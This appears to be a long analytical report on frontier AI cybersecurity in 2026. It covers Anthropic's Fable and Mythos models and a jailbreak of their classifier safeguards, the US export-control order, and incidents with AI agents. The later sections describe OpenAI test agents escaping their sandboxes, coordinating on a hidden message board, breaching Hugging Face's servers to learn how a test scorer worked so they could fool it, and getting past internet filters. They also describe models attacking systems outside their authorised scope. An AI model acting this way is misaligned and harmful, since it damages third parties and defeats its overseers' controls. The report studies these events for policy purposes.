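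Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* quotes two others who disagreed about whether this protection would last. Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, said that such safeguards had repeatedly failed against "even the laziest adversary". The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tried Fable 5 on realistic, authorised break-in work and found that it handed every step to Opus 4.8. O'Reilly's test counts against Guillemet's prediction, at least for lazy adversaries, but a test in the first week cannot show whether the safeguards would withstand months of work by a skilled group.

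On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release. On 9 June, only a week later, it said that it had. It had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, so it may have finished the safeguards that week. Or the two statements may have used different standards. In the first, Anthropic called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it released Fable 5 with safeguards that it considered strong and admitted were imprecise. If so, Anthropic met the safety part of its condition by accepting more false alarms, which it could do without learning much more about how to tell attackers from defenders.

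### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Anthropic described Glasswing as a head start for defenders, so a drop in exploitable flaws could have been another reason to ease the limits. Early repair rates were low. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and the Cloud Security Alliance counted 97 confirmed repairs, or about 6 per cent. The rate was somewhat higher for serious flaws. Maintainers had fixed 75 of 530 that Anthropic estimated were high or critical in severity, or 14 per cent, according to a press report on longform.social.

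The position had improved little by September. The security company VulnCheck found that maintainers had fixed 202 of the project's findings, or 0.8 per cent. Its percentages imply a total of about 26,000 findings, fewer than one in ten of which had reached a maintainer. Another 2,096 reports had reached maintainers and had not been withdrawn, rejected as duplicates or confirmed as fixed. Excluding withdrawn and duplicate reports, maintainers had confirmed fixes for only about 9 per cent of those they received. Some may have fixed flaws without confirming it, so the true figure could be higher.

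Someone has to check each finding, report it privately and write a repair that doesn't break anything else. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's early funding went mostly towards finding flaws, with up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In August it added $35 million in credits for groups that repair open-source software, automate such repairs or try new approaches to security.

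Repairs are quicker when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. CyberScoop reported that Claude Security customers fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Opus 4.8, a weaker model. That is about ten times the number of Glasswing repairs confirmed after five months, although the flaws may have been easier or less serious. The shortage of people to review and write repairs seems to have mattered more than access to the strongest model.

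A patch protects only those who install it, and once it is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Anthropic therefore withholds the details of many flaws until users have had time to update, which also makes its claims hard for outsiders to check. An early search by VulnCheck found 40 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which explicitly named Glasswing.

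These figures make it very unlikely that defenders' progress explains the June release, since maintainers had by then fixed only a small fraction of the known flaws. Anthropic did not claim otherwise. Fable 5 did not end the defenders' head start, because the public cannot use it to exploit the remaining flaws as long as its classifiers work. The unfixed flaws matter if the classifiers fail or if another company releases a similar model without such classifiers.

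Nobody knows whether defenders can ever find and fix every flaw in their software. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, described two possibilities in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The pool of flaws may be huge but finite, or each new model may reveal kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. Mozilla's experience fits parts of both, since successive models left fewer bugs in Firefox but Mythos 5.2 still found many that Mythos 5.1 had missed. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. If new models keep finding bugs that others missed, defenders will need a head start with each generation.

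### Rising capability and rival models

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent on CyScenarioBench, a test of cybersecurity skill, up from 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In the test of rediscovering known flaws, the score rose from 78.3 to 89.6 per cent. Anthropic therefore had no evidence that the danger was smaller than it had feared in April.

The capability was also spreading to cheaper models. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 performs about as well as Opus 5.5 on its other tests of finding flaws. Anthropic kept cybersecurity safeguards on Opus 5.5 as well and put it into the same verification programme. When a capability spreads among one company's models, the company can extend a limit to more of them, so the spread need not weaken the case for the limit. A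 company cannot do this with its rivals' models, and Anthropic expected many rivals to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months.

Competition gives a company a reason to release early even if the risk has not changed. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks thought Fable 5's launch was partly an attempt to be first to market. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), he also gave another reason for the launch: a capability available to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry. Anthropic largely agreed, writing in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best available tools.

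Boehm argues that restriction does more harm than people assumed, because most defenders cannot use the model. This argument does not depend on learning anything about the danger. In the worked example, open release was the better choice in the second period only if the chance of danger was below 4 per cent. If restricted release is worth 2 rather than 4, that limit rises to 5.3 per cent. A developer with the same test results might then open a model that it would otherwise have kept closed.

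Better safeguards remain the most plausible explanation for the general release. Anthropic had made them a condition of release in advance, tried them on a weaker model first, and kept the most dangerous functions blocked. Competition and customer demand probably affected how soon it judged the safeguards good enough, especially since it had never defined that standard.

### Objections to the limits and to the release

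Some critics doubted that the initial restriction was about safety. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. The UK institute's test makes it hard to argue that the danger was invented, but it does not by itself show that Mythos was ahead of its rivals. If Mythos was not ahead, as Schneier argues, keeping it from the public prevented less harm than Anthropic suggested.

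Others worried about who held the capability. Platformer quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now had powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project. Platformer added that this gave thieves a much stronger reason to steal the model. Opening Fable 5 to the public does little to address Piper's concern, because Anthropic still decides who can use the unblocked version, with the US government involved at the highest level. The verification programme spreads access much more widely, but Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion.

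People who thought Anthropic had released Fable 5 too quickly were comparing it with continued restriction, while many users compared it with Mythos 5 and complained about the blocks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought the users' comparison was wrong because Anthropic would not have released the model at all without the classifiers. Users would then have got Opus every time instead of in 5 per cent of cases. He still wanted Anthropic to cut that rate to 1 per cent and then to 0.1 per cent.

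One of Fable 5's limits, which had little to do with attackers, applied to requests for help with building advanced AI. The model at first gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling users. Dean Ball, who had opposed early AI legislation in California, called this "shockingly hostile". *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic quickly changed Fable 5 to refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and to tell the user. Anthropic made this change because customers were angry, without new evidence about risk.

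By November Anthropic had also restricted this kind of help through training. It kept the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 roughly level with Opus 5.5 in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Because both versions share that model, the same limit applies to vetted users of Mythos 5.2 even when its safeguards are lifted.

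## The US export-control order of June 2026 and government review before release

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on general sale, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. Much of the argument during those 18 days was about how serious one jailbreak was, a question that tests can at least partly answer.

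### A review process nobody had built yet

On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of the strongest new models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models to include. Developers could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners", whom officials would help choose.

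Associated Press (2026) described this as a review before public release, but the order's 30-day period precedes the first release to partners, which may come much earlier than public release. Trump stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing. In July, the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order did not define which models it covered. The review could also miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

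Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, when officials still had more than seven weeks to design the review. Accounts differ on whether the government had agreed to the release. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved it, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reported that officials complained Anthropic had released the model without waiting for the government's new AI clearinghouse. Under the order, however, the clearinghouse coordinates the discovery and repair of software flaws and has no role in approving models.

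### From a phone call to a shutdown

On 11 June, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told senior officials that his researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Jassy also told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, according to Fortune (2026).

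At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat they did not explain. The formal letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

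In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick relied partly on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security, a power the department had never used.

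It is doubtful that the law gave the Commerce Department this much power. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department had previously advised companies that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

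### What the government feared

Lutnick's letter referred to the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He seems to have named the kind of risk that the export rules cover, without presenting evidence for it.

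There may have been evidence that was not made public. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nobody has publicly explained the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access with it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasoning. As Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it, the jailbreak got past the protections that separate Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. By Sacks's account, the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks considered a way to operate a cyberweapon serious by definition. He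 added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic publicly objected that a general standard of recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases by every frontier developer. It also said from the first day that other public models could find the same flaws.

In a letter, more than 100 security experts and technology executives asked the government to lift the order. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but not uniquely good, that the order took the best tools away from defenders, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and was especially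 good at writing working exploits. But the public had only Fable, whose safeguards were meant to block such work.

Anthropic focused mostly on how much Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable, while officials focused mostly on what someone else might obtain, given how much the underlying model could do. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level that Mythos had set. On that view, a similar bypass of a weaker model would matter much less, even if it produced the same answers.

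### What the tests established

Anthropic tested its claim by giving other models the tasks in Amazon's report. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that three less capable models (its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

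Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the comparison has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that defenders need this kind of help from AI models.

If the comparison is right, attackers could have got everything Amazon's researchers obtained elsewhere. However, the comparison cannot show how much further the technique might have gone, because a test that even the smallest model passes is too easy to reveal what the strongest one could add. A more informative experiment would apply the technique to tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do, such as writing the Firefox exploits that Mythos Preview produced far more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic says that the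 technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it describes no experiment of this kind.

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also raises more false alarms. The classifier may still not be enough if an attacker can make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The danger is probably smaller in practice, because Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse afterwards and says that the answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

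The most independent check came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that tests new models. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of the government's opinion, and it includes no success rates or hours of testing. If it is accurate, the old safeguards were already very good when the government acted, and the new classifier fixed a fairly small weakness.

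People learned from this about one jailbreak and the protections around it, but nothing new about the abilities of Mythos 5 itself. The comparison with other models needed only systems already available, so a well-staffed testing centre might have run it before the government withdrew the model from the public.

### Why the government lifted the order

Lutnick eased the order in two steps. He first wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). He also exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5, which has many more safeguards, stayed offline.

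This seems backwards if the jailbreak was the main problem, but it makes sense if the worry was about who could access the model. Vetting can keep a foreign intelligence service away from Mythos 5 even if the safeguards are weak, but it cannot do so for a product on general sale, where preventing misuse depends entirely on the safeguards.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. He wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the risks, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

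His stated reasons were therefore better protection and promises about future conduct. He did not say that the government had overestimated the danger. Anthropic had claimed since 12 June that other models could do the same things, so officials knew the most reassuring argument from the start. They spent the 18 days checking it, waiting for the new classifier and negotiating.

Politics may also have affected the order and its withdrawal. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic had sued. Sacks denied any connection. The shutdown also hurt US allies. The MP Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, and French politicians called for less dependence on American technology. The published evidence does not show whether test results alone would have been enough to bring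 the models back.

An order like this can also affect how much anyone learns later. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might make developers less open with the government about their models. A company that expects a 90-minute deadline after admitting a flaw has a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic, however, promised more openness, including earlier access for government testers to its models and safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff to work alongside the evaluators. It also set up a programme for outside researchers to report possible jailbreaks. Anthropic made these promises just after losing its best products for over two weeks, so they may be weak evidence of how willingly other developers would cooperate.

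### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The trouble arose partly because developers and officials had no shared way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale with four criteria. The first two concern what an attacker gains, and the other two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. The right-hand column applies the draft to Amazon's finding.

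| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do much more than with existing tools, including weaker AI models | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different offensive tasks | Probably low, with only one exploit demonstration reported |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little skill or effort | Unclear, because the method was simple but the results were mostly useful for defence |
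| Discoverability | Others can easily find or obtain the technique | Possibly high, because Anthropic called it relatively simple |

The verdict depends on how one combines the scores, and Anthropic has not proposed a formula. Suppose each criterion runs from 1 to 3, and Amazon's jailbreak scores 1 for gain, 1 for breadth, and 3 for each of the other two. A jailbreak that unlocked many advanced attacks but took great skill to find and use would score 3, 3, 1 and 1. Both average 2, but the second is much more dangerous because a well-funded state could still use it. A low score for capability gain should therefore probably limit the total, since a jailbreak adds almost nothing to the risk, however easy it is to use, if what it unlocks is already freely available.

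Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak scores lower once other developers release equally capable models. The scale therefore measures marginal risk, whereas the company's biology tests compare a model with the tools of 2023. A developer using the scale could respond less urgently to a jailbreak even though it could still do as much damage as before.

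Sacks would probably reject a low score for Amazon's finding, because he judged the jailbreak by the abilities it might unlock. The draft does not specify whether testers should score what a technique has produced so far or what experts could produce with it. Scoring only the reported results may make the first report of a serious jailbreak look harmless, but always assuming the worst makes nearly every jailbreak of a strong model an emergency, which is what Anthropic complained of in June.

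Governments would also need to take part in the scoring. The companies drafting the scale sell AI models or invest in companies that do, and a low score lets them keep a product on the market. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start protective measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. An outside judge would be most useful for jailbreaks of intermediate severity, which are harder to judge.

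### GPT-5.6 Sol and the use of requests

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 received partial permission, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. It had shown the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, gave access first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI also said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

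OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol more widely on 9 July, 13 days later. A short limit before launch does much less damage than withdrawing a model that people already rely on. It can also be useful for learning if someone tests the model during the delay and the results affect the decision. Neither the government nor OpenAI seems to have published what officials needed to find out or what they found, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay reduced OpenAI's uncertainty about unforeseen risks.

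The administration's rule was unclear as well. In mid-June an official had told Axios that models at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. The request to OpenAI suggests either that officials considered GPT-5.6 Sol to be at that level or that they had widened the rule. Without a published threshold, a developer has to ask officials whether the rule covers its next model.

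OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, but it came two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that refused. One person familiar with the Anthropic order described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests that developers probably cooperated because resisting would have hurt them more. If so, Trump's statement that his order did not authorise compulsory licensing gave them little practical protection.

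Critics interviewed for Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) objected that the government was regulating by emergency intervention. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, called the process "very ad hoc" and said that people are only as safe as the least safe model on the market. Jassy had made a similar point to Bessent before the order. Restricting one company does little if others have comparable models with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic's comparison suggests that others did have such models for the tasks in Amazon's report.

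### Whether government knowledge accumulates

Some of what officials learned in June should apply to later models. They saw how one jailbreak worked, how long a developer took to block it and how well the safeguards withstood government testing. If they apply the same tests to each new model and keep good records, their decisions should become quicker and more accurate. The classified tests that Trump ordered could serve this purpose.

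It is hard to tell whether this is happening. The administration finished its review framework by 3 August, but an official gave CBS News no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), and the White House does not plan to publish it. Conner (2026) wrote on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

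There are reasons for some secrecy. Publishing a detailed list of tests might help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on them. An opinion column, Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, adds that the government may want to keep what it learns about offensive hacking to itself. But the columnist suspects there is little to hide, because researchers do not yet have good methods for deciding whether a model is safe, and private companies know more than the government. If so, officials may be starting almost from scratch with each model, and secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to notice.

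De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold but keeping the tests secret. She notes that US export rules have for decades set public limits, such as encryption key length, so that companies know when the rules apply while the government's methods stay classified. A similar limit would be harder to write for AI, because no single number measures hacking ability and any list of tasks would soon be out of date. Even an imperfect threshold would have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether finding ordinary software flaws counted as a dangerous ability.

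Other sources of public knowledge have become less dependable. CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its assessments of models, so outsiders cannot compare one model with the next or check what developers say about the centre's findings. Britain's AI Security Institute has provided some of the best independent evidence on Anthropic's models, including the simulated network attack and the early progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In October the US administration reversed its position on sharing models with the institute, which cannot easily build a consistent series of results if its access changes with US policy.

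In late September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. Regular audits could produce the kind of record the June review lacked, provided the auditors use comparable tests from year to year and publish enough for others to check their work. However, the government cannot legally enforce the accord, and the dates for the audits came only on 3 December.

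## Tighter limits after incidents with AI agents in 2026

In June, officials and Anthropic argued about how much a jailbroken model might help an attacker. A month later, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems without being asked. (An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a long task by itself.) Most of what OpenAI learned about its models' hacking abilities in 2026 led it to raise its estimate of the danger and add new limits.

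### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The system card described the rating as precautionary, and OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent in biology was also a precaution. In cybersecurity, High means a model could help with tasks ranging from complex intrusions to developing zero-day exploits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI had warned in December 2025 that coming models might reach that level. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag tests, in which a model proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden piece of data, had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November.

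Critical is a much higher level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that a model reaches it by being able to do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

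OpenAI published this on 7 August, the day after concluding that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, met the Critical threshold. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did. Outside testing also found a large jump in ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some doubt remains about how well Astra can attack the best-defended systems. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that neither Astra nor a later version specialised in security got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges.

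OpenAI released Astra despite the new rating, but first delayed it for more safety testing. The release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to get access within days, but OpenAI kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic had done much the same with Fable 5.

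### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it switched off the safeguards used in customers' versions. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and separate from each other.

On 8 July some agents found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software, and to reach the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some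 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected it to its own tests four days later.

OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. By working together, the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

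Accounts of what the agents were after changed as people learned more. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues came to a different view after reading the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden data that counted as proof of success. But they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

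This difference affects the remedy. If the agents had only been looking for answers, OpenAI could have addressed the problem by storing them more securely. If they were trying to fool the scorer, any system that might reveal how a test is scored could become a target.

Wijk and colleagues had to use AI tools, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

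### What earlier testing had missed

On 9 July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The agents had started their message board the evening before. ExploitGym scores each agent separately, so it could not have measured what hundreds of agents might do together.

But OpenAI had seen warning signs for two months. In May, agents in training that could not complete their tasks began leaving notes for each other on the same server, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the server. It made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found a new way to communicate. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge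 of handling incidents had not understood how significant the messages were.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that agents did more of this probing as training went on.

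Outside testers had already seen something similar on a small scale. Epoch AI describes a case where the UK's AI Security Institute accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task, and the model tried to get into the systems running the test. The information OpenAI needed was available before July, but people had not put it together or acted on it. The argument for easing limits assumes that waiting lets a developer learn, but OpenAI learned much less from May and June than it could have.

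### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests. In one case, it said, its testing partner had chosen a fictional company as the target, but the name matched a real website. That failure is simpler to prevent than OpenAI's, because testers can check whether a name is in use and cut the test off from the internet. But real organisations were still harmed, and up to three months passed before Anthropic told the public.

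At both companies, the harm came from the testing that is supposed to make a later release safer. The worked example assumed that testing is harmless. Restricting a model while running the imperfect test was worth about 2 more than restricting it throughout, so the test would not be worth running if it had more than about a 1.3 per cent chance of causing the loss of 150. The damage in July was far smaller than the catastrophes the example was meant to represent, but the chance of an accident grows with the abilities a developer is trying to measure.

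### The limits that followed

OpenAI and Anthropic responded mainly by limiting their own training and testing.

| Date in 2026 | Limit | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI stops running ExploitGym | OpenAI was using a version of it again by September |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives | Still in force in OpenAI's August report |
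| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules | OpenAI lifted it for each piece of work that came to meet the rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and is holding back its largest planned run | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments | Anthropic described a pause of several weeks |
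| 25 September | OpenAI pauses other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Training resumed in October |
| 28 September | News reports say OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Apparently still unreleased in early November |

The August dates for the training pauses come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI restarted work on Astra under much closer supervision. It encrypted copies of the model, monitored every run in which the model could use tools, and required the model to pass behavioural tests before staff could use it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these measures and says they also shaped the monitoring of customers' use.

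Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked the September pause to another failure, in which an agent in training got past a filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, it resumed in October with stronger protection and with the models cut off from the internet.

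OpenAI lifted its training pauses because it had improved containment. It had not found the models to be less dangerous than it had thought.

This approach is harder to apply to GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI can cut a model off from the internet during training, but customers want agents that work on real systems, where the model's own restraint matters much more. In November, The Insider still called GPT-6 Astra the company's flagship, which suggests GPT-6.1 Astra had not been released.

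### GPT-6 Cyber and the scope test

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit software flaws but attack only targets a researcher has authorised. OpenAI rated it Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the new model scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1 per cent for the older one.

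OpenAI tested whether models stay within their scope by surrounding some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks with services that were easier to break into. Attacking one of those services counted as a violation. Without added safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within scope in 99.93 per cent of graded runs, compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when the instructions were added.

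Over 100,000 runs, those rates would mean about 70 violations by GPT-6 Cyber and about 5,510 by GPT-5.6 Cyber. This is a large improvement, but 70 is still a lot if one violation can do serious damage. Suppose that 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in July, each had an independent 0.07 per cent chance of going out of bounds. There would be a 57 per cent chance that at least one did. But the July agents did not act independently. After one agent set up the main message board, more than 50 others joined within a few hours, so a single violation can lead to many more.

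OpenAI saw no violations with the safety instructions, which is encouraging, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. If OpenAI had seen none in 3,000 independent runs, for example, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.1 per cent. However, OpenAI chose unusually hard tasks and ran them without its normal safeguards, so violations may be rarer in ordinary use than in the test.

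A more serious problem is that the test imitates the July incident, so it covers only one kind of temptation, a weakly defended service next to a task that the model can't solve. A model that has learned to resist this may still exceed its authority in some other way. In OpenAI's own results, Astra never attacked the extra services, while GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4 per cent of runs. But the UK's AI Security Institute gave an early version of Astra a different simulated task, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. Astra completed an attack on software suppliers outside its scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

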